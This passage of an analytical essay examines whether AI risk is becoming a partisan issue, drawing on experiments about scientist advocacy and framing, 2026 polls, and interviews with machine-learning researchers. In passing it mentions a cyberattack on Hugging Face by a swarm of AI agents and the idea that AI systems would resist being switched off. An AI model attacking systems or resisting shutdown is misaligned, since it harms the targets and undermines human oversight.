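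The researchers also asked 128 scientists to predict the penalty. The scientists expected a larger one than the public had imposed, and many said they hesitated to share political views online. If funders and officials also overestimate the penalty for an association, they will avoid AI safety groups more than public opinion justifies.

### Advocating a policy

Supporting a policy seems to damage a scientist's credibility less than supporting a candidate does. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed a nationally representative sample of American adults Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist. ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists than previously thought* reports that five of the six statements they tested harmed neither his credibility nor that of his colleagues. Alabrese and colleagues note that the exception was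 support for nuclear power. *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility*, a 2017 blog post by dana1981, reports that calling for a "strong effort" to limit climate change did no damage.

This result surprised many scientists. In Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, Kotcher says scientists face "a lot of normative pressure" against anything that resembles advocacy. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) that they were not a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions.

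Donner had earlier placed scientists' public statements on a scale, from reporting a finding, through recommending an action, to urging a political tactic such as a protest. Zhang uses this scale to reconcile his result with Kotcher's, since asking people to vote for Biden is near the top and asking for a climate policy is lower down. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differ in other ways. Zhang's used a real journal during a pandemic and an election that people still argued about, while Kotcher's used an unknown scientist. The nuclear exception also shows that advocating a specific policy can sometimes reduce a scientist's credibility.

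An AI safety researcher who asks for mandatory testing of large models resembles Kotcher's scientist, while an AI safety organisation that backs a candidate resembles *Nature*. *Science shouldn't be political* (2026), an ethics paper, concludes that scientists should generally avoid political involvement to preserve public trust. Kotcher's results suggest that this rule would exclude some advocacy that does little harm to public trust.

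### Tying a new risk to an old quarrel

AI risk could also become divisive because of the issues people mention alongside it. Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017), in *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, tested this with Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects. In the spring of 2016, Americans' worry about Zika did not yet vary meaningfully with their ideology or religion.

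The researchers gave each of 2,400 American adults one of three news stories about Zika. All three contained the same health information and official advice. The first presented Zika simply as a public health problem. The second opened with an environmental group's warning that global warming could spread the virus, and the third opened with an anti-immigration group's warning that immigrants could spread it.

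Participants had also answered questions about their values. The two groups furthest apart were egalitarian communitarians, who want less inequality and more collective action, and hierarchical individualists, who accept social ranks and dislike government interference. The table shows each group's average worry about Zika, in standard deviations from the whole sample's average.

| Story | Egalitarian communitarians | Hierarchical individualists |
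|---|---|---|
| Public health | +0.25 | −0.20 |
| Global warming | +0.25 | −0.49 |
| Immigration | −0.05 | +0.16 |

The global warming story made hierarchical individualists less worried, which widened the existing gap between them and egalitarian communitarians. The immigration story reversed the gap, making hierarchical individualists the more worried group and egalitarian communitarians less worried than they were after the plain health story. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Framing by political advocacy groups may jeopardize public understanding of Zika* also describes this drop among egalitarian communitarians.

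Knowing more science did not stop people from believing false claims about Zika. Participants who scored somewhat above average on a test of science comprehension were 27 percentage points more likely to believe in a nonexistent Zika outbreak in Europe if fear of Zika suited their group. They were also 21 points more likely to believe that infected people always notice symptoms soon afterwards. Although this second belief sounds alarming, it could falsely reassure people that a partner without symptoms cannot pass on the virus.

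Support for policies against Zika did not change. Kahan and colleagues point out that participants strongly favoured those policies from the start, which left little room for a difference. But the views of Zhang's participants on climate change did not shift either, even though he reminded them of the endorsement and showed them a quotation about the scientific consensus, which he mistakenly credited to *Nature* instead of *Nature Climate Change*. In both experiments, people's feelings about a source or a risk changed more easily than their positions on what to do or what was true. Few Americans have a settled position on AI policy, so their views on it could be easier to change than their views on climate.

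The Zika stories changed the companion issue and the group giving the warning together, so the results do not show whether an environmental group would have divided readers if it had kept to the health advice. This matters for AI safety, where a group's reputation and the other causes it mentions are often separate problems.

### Radical flanks

Experiments on protest seem at first to give conflicting results about whether radicals help their movements. In six experiments described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people identified less with a cause after reading about extreme protests for it. The causes included animal rights, abortion and opposition to Trump. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports a similar loss of support across three experiments, and counts inflammatory rhetoric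 as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property.

But in 2022 Willer and Feinberg, with Brent Simpson, reported that radicals can raise support for moderates. In two online experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants, people supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics. The moderates looked less extreme by comparison, and people identified with them more.

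These findings are compatible, because the first set of experiments measured support for a whole cause and the second measured support for a separate moderate group. The same protest can lower a person's support for the climate movement and raise their support for groups more moderate than Greenpeace. Surveys of 1,415 people before and after the group Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway in November 2022 are consistent with the second set of findings. Over those two weeks, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. People were not randomly assigned to hear about the protest, so other differences between them could explain part of the change.

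The effect is unreliable. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had participants read a fake newspaper article about a protest with or without a radical flank. The flank raised support for the moderates in a British experiment on university catering (485 people), but only lowered support for the radicals in an American experiment on fracking (455 people). Among the Americans, those who sympathised with the cause reacted most strongly.

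Simpson and his colleagues also found that the moderates gained from radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not from radical demands. This counts against the theory that a call to ban superintelligence makes mandatory testing look like a sensible middle option. People who hear the more drastic demand may not compare the milder one with it. However, these experiments asked ordinary people how much they supported a group, whereas a legislator choosing between two bills has to compare them directly.

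### What experiments on AI have tested

The closest experiment on AI itself concerns wrongdoing by political parties. For *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2025), Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke surveyed 4,451 Americans in June 2024, split about equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents. One group read that Democrats had used AI to deceive voters, another read the same about Republicans, and a control group read nothing. Deceptive uses include faking a recording of an opponent and running networks of bots.

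People strongly disapproved of deceptive AI use, but neither party's favourability dropped significantly, even among its opponents. Learning about the deception instead raised support for stricter regulation of AI, including a ban on its development. The public already had firm opinions about the parties and much weaker ones about AI, so the misuse hurt AI's reputation rather than the parties'.

A simple theory of stigma would instead predict that whoever misbehaved would lose the most. If the pattern extends to AI safety, a scandal involving a famous person could hurt a little-known field more than it hurts that person. But the experiment did not test this. It measured how parties fare when they misuse AI, which is not direct evidence of how people treat a warning from a safety researcher embarrassed by their funder.

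### Scandals and quarrels in other sciences

Retractions come fairly close to a randomized experiment on how fraud affects a scientific field, because researchers working on similar problems usually had no part in the error. In 2015 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared earlier papers on topics closely related to a retracted paper with similar papers elsewhere. After the retraction, the related papers lost 5 to 10 percent of their citations, and the loss lasted. It was larger when the retraction involved misconduct rather than an honest mistake. New papers and funding in the area also declined.

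Experts decide what to cite and fund, so citations and grants are better evidence about researchers and funders than a survey of the public. Those experts may still have reacted reasonably, because a fraudulent result can make a whole line of work look promising when it isn't, and leaving it is then the right response. A donor's financial crime, however, is not evidence about whether a method for testing AI models works, so researchers who reacted only to the quality of the science would ignore it.

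Party cues have a longer history on climate change. In 2021 Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argued that Democrats contributed to Republican scepticism, which is usually attributed mainly to Republican politicians and the fossil fuel industry. Democratic politicians featured heavily in news coverage of climate change, and changes in their messages tended to come before changes in Republican opinion. Republican voters could have learned from this coverage to see climate change as a Democratic issue, even without any Republican telling them to doubt it. The timing doesn't prove that the messages changed Republican opinion, but enthusiastic support from politicians in one party may put off voters in the other.

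The hepatitis B and HPV vaccines offer a cleaner comparison. Both viruses are sexually transmitted and can cause cancer, and American health officials recommended vaccinating adolescents against both. As Kahan and colleagues recount, state health agencies added the hepatitis B vaccine to their schedules through the usual administrative process. Most parents first heard of it from a paediatrician, and vaccination rates rose well above 90 percent. The manufacturer of the HPV vaccine, hoping to establish itself before a competitor arrived, campaigned for state legislatures to make its product mandatory. Many parents then learned about the vaccine from political news, where some commentators called it a "slut shot". Dozens of states rejected the mandates in 2007 and 2008. The vaccines differed in other ways, such as the HPV vaccine at first being only for girls, but the hepatitis B case shows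 that vaccinating adolescents against a sexually transmitted virus did not have to become a partisan fight.

The history of nanotechnology is a closer parallel to the early history of AI safety. Eric Drexler popularized the word with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which imagined machines that could build almost anything atom by atom and warned that self-copying ones might escape control. As public funding for nanotechnology grew, leading chemists and officials defined the field around materials and instruments and excluded his machines. In a public exchange with Drexler, the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that the machines could not work and accused him of frightening children. Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin's 2011 history of the dispute shows how arguments outside the ordinary journals, including in magazines, helped settle who belonged in the field.

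Drexler's own research programme did not flourish, though the rest of nanotechnology did. It is hard to say how much of this was due to his association with fringe ideas. Smalley had technical objections, and some of those who agreed with him would have rejected the same proposal from a less outspoken colleague. But scientists also had an obvious interest in keeping their grants from being associated with stories about runaway machines. AI safety researchers have so far fared better than Drexler, partly because private donors supported them before universities and governments did.

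The effort to protect the ozone layer shows that both parties can keep supporting action on an environmental danger even when it requires regulation. Ronald Reagan's administration backed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, an international agreement to cut the chemicals that destroy ozone, and the Senate approved it unanimously. Scientists had measured a hole over Antarctica, and chemical companies came to cooperate because they could sell substitutes. AI safety researchers have no comparable measurement of the catastrophe they fear most, and a company cannot easily sell a substitute for its most advanced model. The ozone case therefore gives more reason to expect agreement on specific, measurable failures of current AI systems than on the risk of extinction.

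### From survey answers to decisions

Most of these experiments record what members of the public think within minutes of reading something. The people whose reactions matter most to AI safety research are a few hundred funders, officials, employers and senior academics, who make decisions over years. They could react more mildly or more harshly than the people in the experiments.

A funder can read a proposal, check the applicant's record and ask an independent expert, so she should give less weight to a label than someone who looks at an invented profile for a minute. But even a small penalty can decide a close competition. Suppose a foundation scores proposals out of 10 and funds those that reach 7. If it applied the 7 percent penalty that Americans gave moderately Democratic scientists, a proposal worth 7.4 would fall to 6.9 and get nothing, while one worth 9 would fall to 8.4 and still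 be fully funded. A modest bias like this would barely affect the best-known safety groups but would shut out new ones.

The effect of an association could also fade or last over time. Zhang's participants reacted less if they already expected the endorsement, which suggests that old associations matter less. But papers that lost citations after a related paper was retracted did not regain them. Perhaps readers get used to a political affiliation but not to the suspicion that a field's results are unreliable, although nobody has compared the two directly.

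Unlike survey participants, officials can also be blamed for trusting the wrong scientist. None of these experiments recreated that pressure, so the results could easily underestimate how cautious fear of blame makes officials.

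## Polls on whether AI risk has become a party issue

By autumn 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans on most poll questions. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans had been about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. That gap had closed by June 2025, when Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports figures of 50 percent for Republicans and 51 percent for Democrats.

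How far the parties have moved apart since then depends on the poll question. Someone can think AI might kill everyone and still like ChatGPT, or want strict rules for AI companies only because she fears for her job. Four attitudes therefore need separate treatment: worry about extinction (the only one directly about AI risk), the view that AI is moving too fast, support for regulation, and liking for AI companies.

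### Worry about extinction

Democrats and Republicans were at first about equally worried about AI. In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. An advocacy group may word a question to get a high number, but voters in both parties answered the same question, so the wording is a weaker explanation for their agreement.

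YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. YouGov sorted people by ideology, which doesn't match party exactly, but this is one of the few comparisons in which the pollster and the subject stayed the same.

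Conservatives are about as worried as they were in 2023, which doesn't fit the simplest story about association, in which they drop a worry because people they dislike share it. Association could still have kept them from becoming more worried, since they could also see whatever alarmed liberals over those three years.

An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026 asked how high various risks from AI were. Thirty-three percent of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction, including 40 percent of Democrats, 34 percent of independents and 24 percent of Republicans, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was wider on greater economic inequality, an issue that has long divided the parties, with 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans seeing a high risk. On people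 losing the ability to make decisions without AI, the gap was 13 points, and majorities of both parties called the risk high. Clearer Thinking had found a similar pattern in October 2025. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, but conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

The partisan gap also depends on the level of risk being counted. Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026, and grouped them by their 2024 presidential vote. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a significant risk raises the totals to 34 percent on the right and 43 percent on the left, and including those who saw a moderate risk raises them to 61 and 72 percent. A journalist could accurately report from this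 poll that the parties agree or that they are 11 points apart.

In some polls Republicans were the more worried group even in 2026. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52 percent of 1,004 registered voters surveyed from February 28 to March 2 were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The share was 58 percent among Republicans, 61 percent among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, and 63 percent among very conservative voters. But in a YouGov survey from early 2026, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned about a technology causing the end of the human race. One possible explanation, which neither pollster tested, is that "taking control" reminds conservatives of censorship and powerful companies, which the populist right already talks about, while extinction sounds more like an environmentalist's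 warning.

Most people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not treat it as a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3. Twenty-seven percent said human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Such weakly held opinions can change with the wording of the question, and they could change quickly if party leaders took up the subject in earnest.

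### The pace of development

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found the widest party gap in autumn 2026 on whether AI is developing too fast. They interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. Sixty-four percent thought it was, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

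The share of people who say AI is moving too fast is a poor measure of how many worry about catastrophe. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the poll, told the AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also mentioned the film *The Terminator*. A pollster would count him under "too fast", and the total wouldn't show which worry led to his answer.

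A question about pausing AI also raises the issue of competition with China. In the Politico poll, 58 percent of voters on the left and 44 percent on the right wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, while 40 percent on the right wanted it to continue. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports Politico's explanation that many Americans, especially Trump's voters, recognise serious risks but also want to stay ahead of other countries. The AP-NORC poll supports this explanation, since Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competing with China highly important. A Republican who opposes a pause may therefore believe the safety researchers and still think that losing to China would be worse. Changing her mind would take an argument about China, or a treaty, and who warned her about the risks would make little difference.

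Two years earlier, the parties had agreed even when the question mentioned a race between countries. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 75 percent of each party preferred a "careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. But that approach meant keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which is much easier for a Republican to support than a pause on American companies. The two polls therefore can't show how much opinion has changed.

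### Support for regulation

Majorities of both parties want more regulation of AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center in the summer of 2026, found that 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In October a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans favoured stricter rules. The 19-point gap is substantial, but a Republican politician who opposes all regulation of AI disagrees with most of his own voters.

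Republicans and Democrats differ over whom they trust to regulate AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate it effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. A third of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. A Democrat who wants strict rules may not want the Trump administration to write them. If a Democrat wins the White House, Democrats could become the party with more trust in the United States to regulate AI, even if no one's views on AI change.

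Local officials' views shifted much as the public's did. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local policymakers across the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Democrats supported regulation more strongly and consistently, but by the second survey most Republican officials supported it too. The Republicans' shift came while AI was becoming familiar and before national party leaders had said much about it, so their views may have changed since.

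### Liking for AI and the companies that make it

Republicans now view AI more favourably than Democrats do. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, an April 2026 Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters, found that 53 percent of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 61 percent of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. The parties differ less in what they expect from AI. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 45 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans expected its effects to be negative.

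Attitudes to particular companies have changed faster. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of America's most visible companies. Axios reports that OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X widened too. John Gerzema, who runs the polling firm, said that almost all these companies had "shifted to the right". Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring Republicans.

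Anthropic is the exception, with a partisan gap of 1 point. It ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Of the big AI companies, Anthropic has the closest ties to EA, and the Trump administration was furious with it for refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If those ties and that dispute had hurt its reputation among ordinary Republicans, they should have rated it much lower than Democrats did. The most likely explanation is that few people had heard of the ties or the dispute. Some Republicans may also have liked a company that refused to help with surveillance.

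The company figures make it harder to attribute the partisan gap to AI safety researchers' reputation. Democrats may have become more afraid of AI because they associate it with Trump and the executives around him. If so, the gap grew because of the AI industry's association with the right, and AI safety researchers gained listeners on the left without doing anything to earn them. Polls would show the same growing gap under either explanation.

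### The "hoax" posts as a test of party cues

On September 14, 2026, two days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, Trump posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX". According to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*, he also suggested that the people asking for guardrails were the same people who had warned about climate change, which he called a hoax too. Basu (2026) described him in *I am the Hoax Buster* as recasting the debate in personal terms.

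Party cues are rarely as clear as these posts, which also tied a new risk to an old dispute, much as the global warming story did in the Zika experiment. If Zaller is right, worry should have fallen among Republicans, starting with those who follow politics closely.

In a proper test, the same pollster would ask the same question shortly before and after September 14 and report the answers by party. The effect of the posts would be roughly the change among Republicans minus the change among Democrats. Subtracting removes the effect of anything that alarmed both parties equally, such as the July cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents.

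The nearest substitute for such a pair of polls on extinction is the question about AI's speed. When YouGov (2026) asked it for the Economist in early May, 71 percent of Americans said AI was moving too fast. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question about three weeks later. The table compares both polls with the AP-NORC poll.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Democrats saying too fast | Republicans saying too fast | Gap |
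|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | May 9–11 | 77% | 68% | 9 points |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | September 24–28 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

From early May to late September, the Republican figure fell by 14 points and the Democratic figure by 1, so the estimated effect is a fall of 13 points. Measured from the second YouGov poll instead, the Republican figure fell by 12 points and the Democratic figure rose by 5, so the estimated effect is a fall of 17 points. Differences this large are probably not just sampling error.

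They may still have little to do with the posts. YouGov draws its samples from people who signed up to take surveys, while NORC recruits people by randomly selecting their addresses. This difference in method would not change the gap between the parties if it moved both equally, but it would if it moved only Republicans. Pollsters also differ in whether they count independents who lean towards a party as members of it. Answers can also shift sharply for reasons unrelated to Trump. For example, the share of independents who thought AI was moving too fast fell from 69 to 59 percent between the two YouGov polls. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), based on a February survey, reports a national figure of 63 percent, almost the same as AP-NORC's in September, so YouGov's 71 percent in early May may simply have been high.

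Polls from the week of the posts differ on how far Republicans followed Trump. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters from September 15 and 16, gives the most detail. It found that 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, close to the 80 percent of Democrats who did. Although 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's work as president, only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI, and 42 percent weren't sure. The large undecided share suggests that many Republicans had not yet heard Trump's cue, or had heard it and were unconvinced. The margin of error was 4 points for the whole sample and larger for each party.

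CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that views of AI did not closely follow partisanship. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS from September 16 to 18, and those who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways too. But in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), conducted from September 18 to 21, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. Because YouGov conducted both polls within a week, the difference is more likely due to the questions than the method. Asking whether a risk is "very serious" is close to asking whether it is a hoax, and some Republicans may have answered to show support for Trump.

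Several rival explanations would produce the same widening gap:

- Democrats may have reacted against Trump, as Republicans may have done against Democratic messages on climate change. Some who had given AI little thought may have started to worry once he dismissed the danger.
- The gap was already growing. Liberals had been moving since 2023, OpenAI's reputation had split along party lines before September, and Trump had been promoting AI throughout his second term.
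- Other people were sending cues in the same days, from the chief executives who asked for more oversight to Jensen Huang, who called the risks overblown.
- Party membership changes. If Republicans who feared AI began to call themselves independents, the party's average would fall although nobody had changed their mind. Grouping people by how they voted in 2024, as the Politico poll did, largely avoids this.

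In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62 percent of Americans thought AI could put humankind's future at risk, about the same as in August 2025. The national total doesn't show whether the posts had little effect or the parties' views moved in opposite directions and cancelled each other out.

Two pollsters could easily get better evidence. Public First was interviewing people for Politico from the day before Trump's posts to the day after, so it could compare Trump voters who answered before he posted with those who answered afterwards. Fox could repeat its question about AI taking control of humans. In March, 61 percent of MAGA supporters were very or extremely concerned about this, and they are the voters most likely to take a cue from Trump. If their concern dropped sharply while that of other Republicans held steady, the drop would be hard to explain except as a party cue.

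On present evidence, the posts probably widened an existing gap, but they did not turn most Republicans against caution, at least in the first two weeks.

### Which party the public connects with the issue

Few voters seem to see AI risk as a Democratic cause. In July 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on AI, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

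Fox's April survey gave a result that sounds more partisan, with 51 percent choosing the Democrats to handle AI and 46 percent the Republicans. Only about 3 percent chose neither party, which suggests that the question pressed people to choose, and even then they split nearly evenly.

None of these pollsters asked directly whether a person who warns about AI catastrophe sounds like a Democrat. People could trust neither party on AI and still hear such a warning as left-wing. But it would be odd for an issue to belong firmly to one party when about half of that party's members doubt that it would handle it better than the other party.

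### Whether the public recognises effective altruism

A label can put people off only if they know it, but polls about AI usually ask what people fear and what the government should do. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group with roots in EA, asked 2,444 American adults in April 2023 about a pause, regulation and the chance of extinction within 10 and 50 years. Such answers show how worried people are, but not whom they associate with concern about AI.

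The same group had measured recognition of EA separately in 2022, before FTX collapsed. It estimated that roughly 3 to 7 percent of American adults had heard of effective altruism, depending on how strictly it judged their answers. Asking only whether people recognise the name gives too high a number, because survey participants often claim to know things they don't, and "effective altruism" sounds like something a person ought to have heard of. It is better to ask them what it means.

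Recognition of effective altruism (EA) may well have risen since 2022, because Bankman-Fried's trial and the Trump administration's attacks on the movement in September 2026 both put it in the news. Even if recognition has tripled, about four in five Americans would not know the term. So for most voters, EA's reputation can't be the direct reason the parties have moved apart on AI. It could still influence them indirectly, through a politician or broadcaster who knows the label and dislikes it.

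Recognition among the general public is also a poor guide to recognition among the people whose decisions most affect AI safety research. Suppose 5 percent of adults know what EA is, and they include most of the congressional staff, journalists and machine-learning professors who deal with the field. If EA had a bad reputation among them, AI safety researchers could lose jobs and grants, and a national poll would barely detect the problem.

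## What researchers, employers and funders report

People in AI safety describe colleagues who play down their ties to effective altruism, and others who keep quiet about their objections to it. But machine-learning researchers outside the field rarely mention the people they would be associated with when they explain why they don't work on AI risk.

### Why researchers stay out

The best evidence comes from Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, who interviewed 97 researchers in February and March 2022. According to Gates's *Interviews*, 92 of them were randomly selected from submissions to two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other 5 were recommended.

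Gates presented the alignment problem to the researchers through an example. An AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people might pursue something its designers never meant, because nobody knows how to write human values as mathematics. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the researchers called this argument valid, and 40 never did. Thirty of those 55 had not heard of AI alignment before, so they can hardly have been reacting to the reputation of alignment researchers. Those who had heard of it were slightly more likely to accept the argument, whereas they should have been less likely to if the field's reputation put people off. But people who find the argument appealing are also more likely to have come across it already, which could also explain the difference.

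Gates also asked some of them whether they might work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, and nearly all of those said they would first need to learn more, or have a specific research question or some incentive. The others had different priorities or skills, thought the problem was not theirs to solve, or wanted to see examples in current systems. None of these common answers was about effective altruists or LessWrong.

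Politeness may explain part of that. A professor who thinks AI safety researchers belong to a cult might not say so to an interviewer who seems to be one of them. Gates (2022) wrote in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that the relationship between interviewer and researcher affects openness, separately from how persuasive the arguments are, and suspected that interviewers need to be "decently 'in-group'". Gates was also less likely to ask about working on alignment if a researcher had already rejected the arguments, so the most hostile people had less chance to explain why.

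Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and attributed scepticism about catastrophic risks largely to unfamiliarity. For example, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

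The table shows average agreement with four of Field's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
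| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Academics and industry staff disagreed sharply with safety researchers about how dangerous AI is, but they did not think safety work was a waste of time. They seem to be rejecting the field's arguments rather than avoiding association with it. However, only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. About 10 percent of the people Field emailed responded, and people who find AI safety disreputable probably ignored the email.

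None of Field's nine statements covers respondents' opinions of the people in AI safety. Field took the statements from the most common objections in 42 of Gates's interviews, so a complaint about AI safety's associations would have been included only if interviewees had raised it often. Those associations could also be why some researchers are unfamiliar with the subject. A researcher who dismissed LessWrong years ago would never have read about instrumental convergence, and would be counted as uninformed in Field's survey.

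Some answers combine what sounds like guilt by association with a substantive objection. After reading a passage that extrapolated AI progress, one respondent compared it to the books of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The respondent then argued that having as many transistors on a chip as there are neurons in a brain would not produce human-level intelligence, an objection that does not depend on the comparison to Kurzweil.

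Researchers' reading preferences are similarly hard to interpret. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, machine-learning researchers preferred technical pieces by others in their field. Their favourite was by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, and they tended not to like pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, who both worked at the funder Open Philanthropy. The readers may have distrusted Open Philanthropy, but those two pieces were also more speculative.

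Many researchers already accept that the risk is substantial. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes an AI Impacts survey from December 2024, published in September 2026. The 1,489 respondents gave a median chance of 10 percent, and an average of 18 percent, that AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. About a tenth of those contacted replied, so worried researchers may be over-represented. But someone who gives a 10 percent chance and still works on image recognition has not rejected AI safety's central claim. The practical obstacles that Gates heard about seem likelier than disbelief or embarrassment to explain why such people don't work on safety.

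### A wider network

The people AI safety researchers associate with may be changing. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, maps who publishes with whom in the field. It finds that people with hybrid credentials connect universities and companies. A newcomer can now enter through a supervisor or colleague with an ordinary academic career, without first joining a forum or reading group.

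Shazeda Ahmed, who studied those forums and reading groups, thinks the older culture still matters when judging the field's claims. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, argued in its announcement of a talk by her that the community's culture "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". If she is right, researchers can object to the field's associations for a reason relevant to its evidence, because a community that believes it is preventing extinction may publish alarming results too quickly and be slow to question them.

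### People the surveys miss

Nobody has counted the people who considered AI safety research and never entered it. Suppose 200 students think about joining. The field's reputation puts off 30, its arguments fail to persuade 70, and the other 100 join. A survey of those 100 will miss everyone the reputation put off. A survey of machine-learning researchers five years later will include the 30 only if they still work in machine learning and respond.

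People who lost interest in AI safety may misremember why. Someone who lost interest in 2021 might now blame the FTX scandal, which didn't happen until 2022. Universities could avoid this problem by asking the same students about their career plans every year. They could then see whether interest in AI safety dropped after a scandal, and whether it dropped more among students who knew of the scandal's connection to the field.

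### Playing down ties to EA

Prominent people in AI safety have become reluctant to call themselves effective altruists. In his 2025 essay *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, Matt Reardon, who has worked as an adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, complained that people with long histories in the movement were describing themselves as merely close to it. He argued that this was a reaction to the FTX scandal more than a considered strategy. Some local effective altruism groups have also taken neutral names. A new name can be accurate as well as convenient if a group now works almost entirely on AI, as 80,000 Hours decided to do in 2025.

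Playing down a tie can backfire, because a connection that a journalist uncovers looks more suspicious than one the person has already mentioned. A reporter for VentureBeat interviewed people at Anthropic and the research organisation RAND about AI security, then discovered that three of them had close ties to EA. They may not have thought the ties relevant to a conversation about protecting models from theft. In Zhang's experiment on *Nature*, trust fell most among people who hadn't known about the endorsement, which suggests that disclosing a tie early would damage trust less.

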